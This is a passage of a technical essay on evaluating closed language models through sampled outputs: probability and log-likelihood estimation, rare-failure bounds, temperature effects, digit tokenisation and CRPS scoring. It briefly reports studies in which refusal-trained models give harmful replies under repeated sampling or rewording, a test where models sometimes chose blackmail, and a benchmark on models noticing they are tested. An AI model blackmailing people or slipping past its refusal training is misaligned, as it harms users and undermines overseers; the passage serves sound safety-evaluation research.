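These are prices for a single question, so a 1,000-question test costs 1,000 times as much. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures whether models recognise that they are being tested, puts the cost of replicating its experiments at $2,627, about the price of estimating one probability of 0.001 with reasoning on. Developers usually halve the price of requests sent in batches, but the relative costs stay the same. If the API returned log-probabilities, one call with reasoning off could give the exact probability of a one-token answer.

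Some studies can use much rougher estimates because they combine many of them. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) asks a model yes-or-no questions and predicts its performance from the probability that it answers "yes" to each one. Probabilities estimated from samples worked about as well as the true ones.

The probability of a long text is much harder to estimate by repeated sampling. If each token of a 20-token text has a probability of 0.5, the whole text has a probability of 0.5²⁰, so it appears about once in a million samples. Estimating that probability to within 10% would take about 105 million samples.

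An evaluator who can make the model continue a supplied text needs fewer samples. They can give it the first token and count how often the second follows, then give it the first two, and so on. With 2,000 samples at each of the 20 positions, or 40,000 in total, the product of the estimates has an error of about 10%. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimated next-token probabilities this way for the open model OLMo-7B. The estimates' correlation with the true values was 0.71 with one sample per position and 0.92 with 16. This method needs prefilling, which recent Claude models do not support.

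### Why the log-likelihood is harder

Negative log-likelihood sums logarithms, so an evaluator needs to estimate log p instead of p. If m of n samples match the text, the obvious estimate is log(m/n), but this is minus infinity when no sample matches. One such item makes the total for a whole dataset infinite.

A common fix is to add one to both the number of matches, m, and the number of samples, n, and use log((m + 1)/(n + 1)). With 100 samples and no matches, this gives −4.6. It would nearly always give −4.6 for outcomes with a probability of 0.001 or one in a million, whose true logarithms are −6.9 and −13.8. This would remove most of the penalty for a model that gave the real outcome almost no chance.

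No other formula can remove this bias for every p while n is fixed. The probability of getting m matches in n samples is a polynomial in p, so the average value of any estimator based on the number of matches is also a polynomial in p. A polynomial stays finite as p approaches 0, but log p falls without limit, so the average cannot equal log p for every p.

The way out is to let the number of samples vary. Inverse binomial sampling, which van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, developed for simulations of human behaviour, keeps drawing until a sample matches the observed outcome. If the first match is sample number K, the estimate is

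−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1))

or 0 if the first sample matches. For example, a first match on the fourth sample gives −(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = −1.83.

The estimate is unbiased because the term 1/k enters the sum only if the first k samples all miss, which has probability (1 − p)^k. The average estimate is therefore −Σ (1 − p)^k / k, which equals ln p.

The method takes 1/p samples on average, so unlikely outcomes need more samples than likely ones. The variance of its estimate of ln p never exceeds π²/6 (a standard deviation of at most 1.28), and averaging repeated runs reduces it. For small p, reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 164/p samples in total. Plain counting could reach similar precision with about 100/p samples, but only if the evaluator already knew roughly how small p was.

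Removing bias matters most when an evaluator adds up many items. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that bias grows in proportion to the number of items, while random error grows only with its square root. With plain counting, a single item whose probability is below 1/(2n) can shift the total by a point or more, and researchers often treat a gap of 5 to 10 points as strong evidence for one model over another.

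For the 20-token text above, inverse binomial sampling takes about 40 samples if the API will continue each supplied prefix. One estimate has a standard deviation of 3.4 around the true log-probability of −13.9, and averaging 100 estimates reduces this to 0.34. If the API will not continue a prefix, the evaluator must sample until the whole text appears, which takes about a million samples for a single estimate.

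Some other scores avoid the problem. If the model gave probability p to the outcome that happened, the Brier score is (1 − p)². This is the chance that two independent samples both miss the outcome, so an evaluator can estimate the score without bias from two samples. CRPS, the score Gruver and colleagues used for GPT-4, can also be estimated from samples without taking a logarithm. Plaud and colleagues found the same divide between scores with their threshold method. Hiding the probabilities adds at most 1/3 to the variance of each question's Brier score. For the log score, it adds 1/p − 1 − (ln p)², which is about 78 at p = 0.01 and has no upper limit.

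### Rare harmful behaviour

Safety evaluators often sample a model many times and see no failures. If n samples contain no failures, the failure rate p could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. After 1,000 samples without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million requests.

To bring the bound down to one in a million, an evaluator needs three million replies without a failure. At 500 tokens each with reasoning off, these would cost about $39,000 from Claude Opus 5, excluding the cost of checking them. A rate of one in a million can still matter. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure that rare could happen thousands of times daily.

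The bound covers only the kind of request that the evaluator sampled. If all the samples came from one prompt, it applies to the failure rate on that prompt. If each came from a different prompt drawn at random from real use, it applies to the average failure rate across that use.

Testing a model with one reply per request can miss harmful behavior that repeated sampling reveals. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models that had been trained to refuse them. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always output its most likely token. When sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

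Another model judged which replies were harmful, and its mistakes could inflate these figures. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests that the tested model always answered safely would still get at least one flag in 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes.

In one study, a second model reworded each request 25 times without trying to break the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. An evaluator with a fixed budget may therefore learn more by trying many wordings than by repeating one.

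To estimate rare failures with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal values to make an unsafe version that produces harmful replies more often, sample from that version, and correct for the change. Each harmful reply x counts as

p_target(x) / p_unsafe(x)

If a failing reply sampled from the unsafe version has a probability of 0.2 under that version and 0.00002 under the original model, it counts as 0.0001 of a failure. This method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires prompt scoring to get the original model's probability for a supplied text. The technique used to make the unsafe version also requires access to the weights, although the paper suggests that future methods might need only prefilling and output probabilities.

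Liu and colleagues' method avoids the correction. It generates many replies at once, pausing at intervals to copy the partial replies that look most likely to turn harmful and drop some of the others. It weights each partial reply and adjusts the weights so that copying does not change the estimated probability. The method requires an API that can continue a partial reply.

Choosing which partial replies to continue may also require access to the model's internals to be worthwhile. In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text about once in 80,000 samples. Choosing partial replies by the toxicity score of their text so far was less efficient than plain sampling. Using the model's internal values early in the reply made the method about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but estimates from individual runs still varied by more than the probability being estimated. The toxicity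 score alone did well on another prompt, so a text-only version might sometimes help, but only if the API allowed prefilling.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a small test to the most dangerous in a much larger set. They estimate each prompt's probability p of causing a failure, take the ten highest values, and fit a line to −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of prompts.

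Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will fail about 1 time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 time in 60.

Most of the experiments in "Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" used log-probabilities to measure how likely Claude was to give one specific harmful sentence, or a key word in it, which takes a single pass through the model. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, whose public API does not provide log-probabilities. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

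Fitting the line does not require log-probabilities. Jones and colleagues repeated the test by drawing 100 or 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their forecasts of the highest failure probability were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. The average error with log-probabilities was much larger, but those experiments covered far smaller probabilities, which would show up as zero in 100 samples. An outsider could use this method on a closed model if some prompts already fail fairly often, but would have nothing to extrapolate from if none failed during the test.

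### Reasoning models

Even with the weights, no one can calculate exactly how likely a realistic reasoning model is to give a particular answer, because that probability is a sum over every line of reasoning the model might write. If a model had two plausible choices at each of 100 points in its reasoning, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ lines of reasoning to sum over.

Finding the most likely line of reasoning would not solve this, because *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) explains that an answer can be very probable when many lines of reasoning lead to it, even if each one is unlikely. Turning reasoning off does not help either, because *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* treats the probability without reasoning as a different quantity.

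Researchers who have a model's weights also use repeated sampling. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) tracked how the likely answer changed as 16 open-weight models reasoned. They stopped the reasoning at every sixteenth token and sampled 16 continuations from each point. A 600-token reasoning trace takes about 600 continuations, and they say the method requires a lot of computation. With only 16 samples, an estimated answer probability near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.125.

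Log-probabilities can still make the sampling more efficient. A researcher can average the probability that the model assigns to an answer at the end of each run, instead of counting how often it gives that answer. This saves fewer samples when the model is more certain by the end of a run. If 70% of runs end with a probability of 0.99 for answer A and the rest end with 0.01, averaging needs only about 5% fewer samples than counting.

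Log-probabilities reduce the number of runs needed by much more when a rare answer remains possible after every line of reasoning. If every run's reasoning leaves a 0.001 chance of a harmful answer, the log-probability from a single run can reveal that chance, whereas an evaluator counting harmful answers would probably see none in 100 runs. Importance sampling would require more than log-probabilities for the visible answer, because its correction also uses the probability of the reasoning.

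This is good evidence that outputs alone are often sufficient. To estimate how often a reasoning model gives a fairly common answer, an outsider uses much the same method as someone with the weights, and the main disadvantage is the extra money and time. The case for relying on outputs is weaker for questions about why the model gave that answer.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) restarted open-weight models partway through their reasoning. In a test where models sometimes chose blackmail, they removed individual sentences and sampled 100 new continuations from each point. Sentences that laid out a plan affected the decision more than sentences about self-preservation, which had little effect. The method needs only sampled text from the model, but researchers must be able to read the full reasoning and restart it at a chosen sentence, which APIs that hide the reasoning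 do not allow.

### What is lost when the temperature is fixed

Sampling measures how often a service gives an answer, which depends on both the model's probabilities and the provider's settings. If the answer is a single token and the evaluator knows the temperature T, they can undo the temperature's effect by raising each frequency to the power T and rescaling the results so they sum to 1. At T = 0.5, for example, frequencies of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This does not work for the final answers of a reasoning model, because the temperature also affected every token of the reasoning.

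An evaluator who can adjust the temperature can also measure rare answers with fewer samples. Suppose a model must answer A or B in one token and gives B a probability of 0.0001. At a temperature of 1, estimating this probability to within 10% takes about a million samples. At a temperature of 2, B appears about 1% of the time, and the evaluator needs only about 41,000 samples to calculate the original probability with the same precision. In practice, a high temperature also makes thousands of irrelevant tokens more likely, so the reduction would be smaller. Evaluators can't use this method if the API fixes the temperature at 1.

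Losing access to a temperature of 0 matters less for estimating probabilities. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that deterministic generation follows one path and discards all others, however probable. At temperature 0, a model that assigns a 51% probability to A and 49% to B would answer A every time.

When an API fixes the temperature, evaluators also can't check whether a result depends on it. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that higher temperatures spread the models' answers more widely and made the models settle on an answer later. The effect on accuracy differed between models, so a comparison at one temperature may not hold at another.

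Evaluators need to know the provider's settings to correct for them, and Michaelov and colleagues warn that a provider may not even use a publicly known sampling method. A change in the settings could also look like a change of model, which complicates tests of whether the model has changed.

The log-probabilities an API reports may not match how it samples answers. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of how to protect exercises from AI cheating, averages the probabilities from repeated calls when they do match and counts the returned answers when they might not. Its final detector uses 30 calls so that the same method works with every provider.

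Cutting off unlikely tokens causes an error that more samples cannot fix. With a top-p of 0.99, some tokens never appear, although the model gives them a small probability. Counting would estimate their probability as zero, and inverse binomial sampling would never stop. The remaining tokens become up to about 1% more likely at each position, which can raise the probability of a 20-token text by 22% and that of a 500-token text by a factor of about 150.

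If a safety test finds no failures under sampling settings that exclude some tokens, that result may not hold for the same model under other settings, where those tokens could appear.

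## How digit tokenisation affects tests that use numbers

A tokeniser determines which digits of a number share a token, and this can change how well a model adds or forecasts. A low score on a numerical test may therefore partly reflect how the evaluator wrote the numbers. Neither more samples nor log-probabilities can correct for this. Evaluators can check for it through any API by running the same test in several number formats. Finding out how a closed model splits digits is harder, because Anthropic and Google do not publish the tokenisers for Claude and Gemini.

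### How tokenisers split numbers

OpenAI built GPT-3's tokeniser with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common pair in a sample of text. Only some strings of digits end up with their own token. Singh and Strouse (2024) point out in *Tokenization counts* that 710 can have a token while 711 has none. The points where a number is split into tokens follow no clear pattern, and changing one digit can move all of them.

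Other tokenisers follow simpler rules. Llama 2's gives every digit its own token. GPT-4's has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left. The source code of OpenAI's tokeniser library, tiktoken (reproduced by Glama), shows that a fixed pattern first cuts text into pieces, with at most three digits in a piece for both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* explains how to load the tokeniser for a named model, so anyone can check how it splits a number.

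Here is how three models' tokenisers split the same number:

| Model | 42235630 | 4 2 2 3 5 6 3 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 422, 35, 630 | 8 tokens, one per digit |
| Llama 2 | 4, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 3, 0 | 15 tokens: 8 digits and 7 spaces |
| GPT-4 | 422, 356, 30 | 15 tokens: 8 digits and 7 spaces |

### Why LLMTIME put spaces between digits

LLMTIME, the forecasting method that Gruver and colleagues tested on GPT-3 and GPT-4, depends on how the tokeniser treats spaces. To turn a series into text, it rescales the values so that most are small, rounds them to a fixed number of decimal places, drops the decimal points, and puts spaces between digits and commas between time steps. At two decimal places, the rescaled values 0.51, 4.2 and 13.07 become "5 1 , 4 2 0 , 1 3 0 7". The model continues the string, and reversing the steps turns its output into forecasts.

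The spaces helped GPT-3 because its tokeniser can join a space to the digit that follows, so " 2" is a single token. Each digit then has its own token, and the model is less likely to make errors by producing an unusual group of digits. Llama 2 already had one token per digit, so the spaces became extra tokens that carried no information and made the text less like its training data. Gruver and colleagues found that the spaces made Llama 2's forecasts worse.

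Putting spaces between digits did not work for GPT-4 either. Its tiktoken pattern does not combine a space and a digit into one token, so each digit gets its own token but a space token comes between it and the next digit, as with Llama 2. Gruver and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 its numbers without spaces, which left the tokeniser to group the digits. A value of 999 is then one token, but 1000 is two, "100" and "0", so the pattern of tokens changes when a series crosses 1,000.

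GPT-4 forecast worse than GPT-3, and Gruver and colleagues give tokenisation as one of the reasons. Their comparison does not show how much tokenisation mattered, because GPT-4 had also been through chat training, and they tuned GPT-3's settings by likelihood, which they could not do for GPT-4. Chat training might explain much of the gap, since the chat versions of Llama 2 typically forecast worse than the base versions even though both use the same tokeniser.

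### Grouping digits from the left or the right

Singh and Strouse provide clearer evidence that digit grouping can matter, because they changed the grouping and kept the model the same. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 90 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, at a temperature of 0. OpenAI's chat interface accepts text but not tokens, so they used commas to make the tokeniser group digits from the right.

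One of their problems shows the difference:

| | Without commas | With commas (comma tokens left out) |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| Second number | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Sum | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

With commas, each group of digits in the answer is the sum of the matching groups in the two numbers being added, plus any carry. Without commas, the answer's extra digit shifts its groups out of line with those of the two numbers.

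With eight solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 got 75.6% of the addition problems right when the numbers had no commas and 97.8% when they did. GPT-4 improved from 84.4% to 98.9%. On a larger set of 1,300 problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy without commas was about 94% when the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, but only 8.25% when it had more digits than both. In nearly all of its wrong answers to the second group, the first three digits were right and the fourth, which starts the second token, was wrong.

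Singh and Strouse suggest that the model was guessing the fourth digit and that its few right answers were mostly luck. Their evidence came from log-probabilities rather than the answers alone. By then, OpenAI's chat interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens at each position, so they could calculate a lower bound on the entropy. On the problems with longer answers, this bound was about 2.06 whether the model was right or wrong, not far below the 2.30 of an even choice among ten options.

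Commas could have helped for other reasons, such as being common in training data. Singh and Strouse tested this by replacing them with spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs, and accuracy stayed about the same. Separators also add tokens, which could have helped by giving the model more computation before it answers. But accuracy did not recover when they used separators to group the digits from the left, or when they added spaces around the plus and equals signs.

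GPT-3.5 could also add the commas itself. When the examples showed it how to rewrite a problem with commas before solving it, accuracy rose nearly to the level for problems that already had commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less. The model could sum these numbers, but did not regroup the digits unless prompted.

The effect was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 than in the March version, but it grew stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assume was a smaller model.

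### Newer models and reasoning

Some models from 2025 still show signs of digit grouping. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on adding pairs of equally long numbers, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, where its tokeniser leaves no shorter group at the end.

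The errors were also consistent with the models' tokenisers. A common mistake was to add the numbers with one of them shifted sideways. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted it by three digits, while the Gemini models and the open-weight Gemma 3, which appear to use one token per digit, usually shifted it by one.

The models that use single-digit tokens made more of these shifting errors, but the models compared also differ in size and training, so this does not show whether single-digit tokens are better or worse overall. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens consistently gave better arithmetic. In most of its errors, Claude Opus 4.1 instead carried a 1 when it should not have, or failed to carry one. Bie and colleagues found that these errors behaved largely like independent slips,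 so changing the digit grouping might not remove them.

Reasoning could help a model with digit grouping, since the model can rewrite a problem before solving it, as GPT-3.5 did when prompted. GPT-5 is a reasoning model and still showed the three-digit pattern, but Bie and colleagues did not vary how much it reasoned, and their prompt told it to write only the answer.

*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared models with and without long reasoning. Both kinds were excellent at addition, but the models that reasoned little or not at all did very poorly on multiplication and division. Long reasoning improved the results but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation, which would cost about $0.13 to $0.75 at Claude Opus 5's price for output tokens. The comparison shows that reasoning can make up for weak arithmetic, but not that it removes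 the effect of digit grouping.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, reports that more reasoning can introduce errors on tasks a model already does well. The longest numbers each model could handle with at least 90% accuracy varied sharply by task. For example, Claude handled much longer numbers when comparing decimals, while Gemini led on counting. The paper links these differences to the tokenisers, but differences in training could also produce them.

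A more direct test would give one model the same problems in several number formats, with reasoning off and then at several effort levels. If reasoning removes the effect, the gap between formats should close as effort rises. An evaluator could run the full test on Claude Opus 5, but could only compare effort levels on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Evaluators also need to decide whether to allow tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more accurate in Bie and colleagues' tests when it could run code, because it usually used a short program to do the addition. It still made mistakes when it did not use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. A test without tools measures the model's own arithmetic, but may underestimate the accuracy of a product that can run code.

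### Closed models with unpublished tokenisers

Anthropic and Google let developers count the tokens in a text, but do not show where each token begins and ends. *The African Language Tax* (2026), which compares how efficiently tokenisers handle African languages, leaves out Claude and Gemini for this reason. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) examines whether 120 papers accounted for differences in digit tokenisation when they compared models. Its list of tokenisers also omits closed models.

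Counts still reveal something about how these models handle digits:

| Model | Digits per token | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | Up to three, from the left | Published tokeniser |
| Gemma 3 | One | Published tokeniser |
| Claude 2.1 | Irregular | Singh and Strouse's inspection of its vocabulary |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Haiku 4.5, Fable 5.1 | Apparently up to three | Token counts |
| Gemini 2.5 | Apparently one | Token counts, and its link to Gemma's tokeniser |

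*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) counted tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1 while adding digits to a number one at a time. The count rose at the first digit and at every third digit after that, up to the fortieth. This fits grouping in threes from either the left or the right, because a number with k digits takes k/3 tokens, rounded up, in both cases. For example, 42235630 takes three tokens whether it is split as 422, 356, 30 or as 42, 235, 630. The counts therefore can't show the direction of grouping, which mattered most in Singh and Strouse's experiments.

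An evaluator could look for further evidence by testing addition with and without commas in the numbers. If the tokeniser already grouped digits from the right, commas would not change the groups, so a large improvement with commas would suggest that it groups them from the left. Repeating the test with an unusual separator, such as a hash sign, would help rule out familiarity with commas as the cause.

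The counts also suggest that, on Claude, LLMTIME's spaces would become separate tokens between the digits. *Watermark Claims Under Test* found that a space before a number takes its own token on both models, as it does on GPT-4.

Anthropic describes its token counts as estimates. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) warns that such counts are easy to over-interpret, because models in the same family can have different tokenisers and a provider can change how it counts.

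### When a new version changes the tokeniser

With Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic introduced a tokeniser, also used in later Opus models, that turns the same text into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content. Anthropic must have changed how it handles digits at least once before that, since Claude 2.1 split them irregularly and Opus 4.1's token counts fit regular groups of three. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, released a tool that counts the same text's tokens on several Claude models. He thought Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to change the tokeniser, which may be true of the recent models his tool compares.

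The change affects any comparison that uses tokens as a unit. If an evaluator keeps an old limit of 1,000 output tokens, Opus 4.7 may only be able to write as much text as about 740 tokens held before, and it could lose marks because the API cut off its answers. In Opus 5, the same limit also covers reasoning. Anthropic advises developers to raise their limits and retest any code that assumes a fixed number of characters per token.

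Tokenisation also affects cost. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 have the same price per token, but the same text can cost up to 35% more to process on Opus 5 because it uses more tokens. If a study reports that a newer model used 20% more tokens to solve a task, the model may not have written more text. Counting characters or words in the visible answer avoids this problem, although it leaves out hidden reasoning.

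It is less clear whether the new tokeniser affects arithmetic. Token counts for runs of digits were the same for Haiku 4.5, released before the change, and Fable 5.1, released after it, so the extra tokens may come mostly from other kinds of text. Anthropic says the tokeniser contributes to better performance on many tasks, but outsiders can't check this because they can't run the new model with the old tokeniser. If Opus 4.7 scores higher than Opus 4.6 on a numerical test, either the tokeniser or the rest of the model could be responsible.

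### Testing several number formats

A low score can come from a real weakness or from the format of the test. GPT-3.5's trouble with numbers written without commas was a real handicap for users who typed them that way. But the model could usually add eight-digit numbers when they had commas, so it would have been wrong to conclude from those results that it could not add them at all.

To tell a real weakness from an effect of the format, an evaluator can write the same problems in several formats and report every score. Here is an invented example:

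| Format | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 8302080 | 76% | 88% |
| 8,302,080 | 97% | 90% |
| 8 3 0 2 0 8 0 | 93% | 87% |
| Gap between best and worst | 21 points | 3 points |

A test that used only plain numbers would rank model B above model A, but A does better in the other two formats. A's low score on plain numbers comes mainly from the format, whereas B makes errors in all three. Poor scores in every format would be better evidence of a real weakness in arithmetic.

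Choosing each model's best format after seeing the results would overstate its ability, because some formats will do better by chance. With 100 problems and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points. It is safer to choose the format on one set of problems and report the score on another.

Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Llama 3.3 on 336 arithmetic problems. They wrote the problems in six number formats used in different countries, and also without separators between groups of digits. When models had to answer in the same format as the question, they did best with the format common in the United States, as in 922,436.38, and worst when the comma and the point swapped places, as in 922.436,38.

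Tokenisation can't explain that difference for GPT-4o, since its tokeniser splits both versions in the same places. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the models had seen numbers separated by points mostly in other contexts, such as internet addresses. Across all formats, accuracy also fell as tokens per digit rose. A gap between formats therefore shows that the way the evaluator wrote the numbers affects the result, but not that the tokeniser is the cause. Separators that produce the same groups of digits, like those Singh and Strouse used, help to isolate the tokeniser's effect.

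Adding two solved examples in the same format to the prompt raised accuracy by 20% to 60%, while simply describing the separators hardly helped. Evaluators should include examples in each format, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the model did not know how to write its answer.

Forecasting tests need the same check. Besides trying plain and spaced digits, an evaluator could rescale a series to whole numbers below 1,000, so that GPT-4's tokeniser gives each value a single token. However, this leaves at most three digits of precision.

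With an open-weight model, a researcher can change the tokens without changing the text. In *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) build numbers from single-digit tokens, even where the tokeniser would have merged the digits. A researcher could use this to compare grouped and separate digits without adding spaces or commas, though a model might do badly with separate digits just because it rarely saw them in training. Closed chat APIs accept only text, so outside evaluators have to split digits with separators and can't completely rule out the separators' own effect.

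## Scoring numerical forecasts by likelihood and by CRPS

An outsider needs only sampled forecasts to calculate the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which grades each forecast value fairly but doesn't show whether a model links successive values correctly. It also hardly distinguishes an outcome the model gave a one-in-a-thousand chance from one it gave a one-in-a-million chance. Likelihood captures both, but CRPS has the advantage of penalising a near miss less than a wild one. Where Gruver and colleagues could calculate both scores, the two mostly agreed. GPT-4 therefore probably did forecast worse than GPT-3 in their tests, but the tests can't show why.

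### From digit probabilities to a density

Standard forecasting methods usually describe the next value with a probability density, a curve where the area under any range is the probability that the value falls in that range. A language model instead assigns probabilities to strings of digits. Gruver and colleagues converted these digit probabilities into a density so that the two kinds of forecast could be compared by likelihood.

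With n digits after the decimal point in base B, each string stands for a bin of values that is B⁻ⁿ wide. LLMTIME spreads the string's probability p_k evenly across its bin. The density is p_k divided by the bin's width, or in logarithms:

log p(x) = log p_k + n log B

Suppose the next value is 0.51, which LLMTIME writes as "5 1 ,". If the model gives the 5 a probability of 0.5, the 1 a probability of 0.4 and the comma a probability of 0.3, the string's probability is their product, 0.06. The comma's probability is included because another digit in its place would make a different number. At two decimal places the bin is 0.01 wide, so the density is 0.06 / 0.01 = 6. The formula gives the log density as −2.81 + 4.60 = 1.79, which is the natural logarithm of 6. Because a density can exceed 1, the NLL of a good forecast can be negative, here −1.79.

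The term n log B stops the number of digits from changing the score by itself. A third decimal place splits the bin into ten smaller bins. If the model spreads the original bin's probability evenly over them, each gets 0.006, and the density is still 0.006 / 0.001 = 6.

LLMTIME rescales each series first, so one more term, log |dx/dz|, converts the density back to the original units z. If the original values were 50 times the rescaled ones, the density would fall from 6 to 0.12, because the same probability would cover a range 50 times as wide. Without this term, a forecaster could improve its score just by choosing a different scale.

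Even for GPT-3 these likelihoods were approximate. A model gives some probability to tokens that can't be part of a number, and a fair comparison should exclude that probability. OpenAI's API returned only the five most likely tokens at each position, so Gruver and colleagues added up the probabilities of the non-numerical tokens on that list and rescaled the rest. If a digit has a probability of 0.45 and the non-numerical tokens total 0.10, the digit's adjusted probability is 0.45 / (1 − 0.10) = 0.50. This method misses non-numerical tokens outside the top five, so the likelihood comes out slightly too low.

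"Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters" also uses likelihoods to study why GPT-3 can forecast. In one experiment, software fitted five formulas of increasing complexity to the first 140 points of a noisy series generated from x + cos(x), and GPT-3 assigned a likelihood to each formula's continuation of the series. The highest likelihood went to formulas that fitted well without being too complicated, which suggests that the model's preference for simple patterns helps it forecast. The experiment could not have been run on GPT-4, because its API did not return likelihoods for text supplied in the prompt.

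### GPT-3 and GPT-4 on the same series

The main test of probabilistic forecasts used eight real series that come with Darts, a forecasting library. Gruver and colleagues held back the last 20% of each series and drew about 20 forecasts of it. LLMTIME, running on GPT-3 or Llama 2 70B, beat every other method on both NLL and CRPS overall, and on almost every series. The other methods included ARIMA (a standard statistical method), several neural networks trained on each series, and PromptCast, which uses a written question to prompt a language model for the next values.

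GPT-4's CRPS on these series was significantly worse than GPT-3's. Both models got the same score here, so the choice of score did not create the gap. But almost everything else about the two runs differed:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Spaced, one token each | Unspaced, up to three per token |
| Prompt | The series alone | Chat instructions to continue the series and write only numbers |
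| Scaling and precision | Chosen for each series by likelihood on held-back data | One fixed choice for all series |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 |
| Scores available | NLL and CRPS | CRPS |

GPT-3 could therefore be tuned over up to 32 combinations of scaling and precision for each series, while GPT-4 used only one. The lack of likelihoods for GPT-4 prevented this tuning and also removed a second score that could have confirmed the result.

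On synthetic series with a fixed rule and no noise, GPT-4 did considerably better than GPT-3, although it sometimes stopped producing usable numbers partway through. On the Darts series, its central forecasts were only slightly worse than GPT-3's, and its main weakness was badly calibrated uncertainty. Gruver and colleagues blame tokenisation and chat training, but the top-p setting may also have contributed. When one token holds a whole three-digit value, a top-p of 0.8 removes the least likely values directly, which makes the forecasts too narrow.

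Comparing Llama 2's base and chat versions isolates the effect of chat training better than comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4. Gruver and colleagues tested both versions at three sizes, with the same settings or the same range of temperatures, and could score all six models on both NLL and CRPS. The chat versions tended to do markedly worse on both, though this doesn't show how much of GPT-4's gap is due to chat training. The GPT-3 model may also not have been a pure base model. For the synthetic series it was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions.

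Base models that did better on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark, also tended to forecast better by both scores. The scores differed more when Gruver and colleagues deleted values from a series. Llama 2 70B's likelihoods held up much better than those of standard methods that filled the gaps by interpolation, but its CRPS was only competitive with theirs. A researcher who could compute only CRPS would have reported a smaller advantage.

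Samples and likelihoods also diverged on a synthetic series that combined a straight line with a cosine wave. GPT-3 gave a high likelihood to the correct pattern but had trouble producing it when sampled. Gruver and colleagues suggest that the correct continuation was very likely compared with any other single continuation but still not typical of the model's output. An outsider who saw only the samples would have concluded that GPT-3 had not picked up the pattern.

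### Calculating CRPS from samples

CRPS compares two curves. One is the forecast's cumulative distribution F(z), the probability it gives to a value of z or less. The other is what a forecaster who knew the outcome y would have drawn, which is 0 below y and 1 from y upwards. The score is the squared gap between them, added up over all values of z:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

The same quantity has a form that is easier to estimate. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, then:

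CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The first term is the average distance between the draws and the outcome. The second lowers the score as the draws spread out, so that a forecast isn't penalized for reflecting real uncertainty. A forecast that always gives the same number has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same units as the data.

With n samples x₁ to xₙ, the obvious approach is to put the samples straight into this formula. This is the plug-in estimator:

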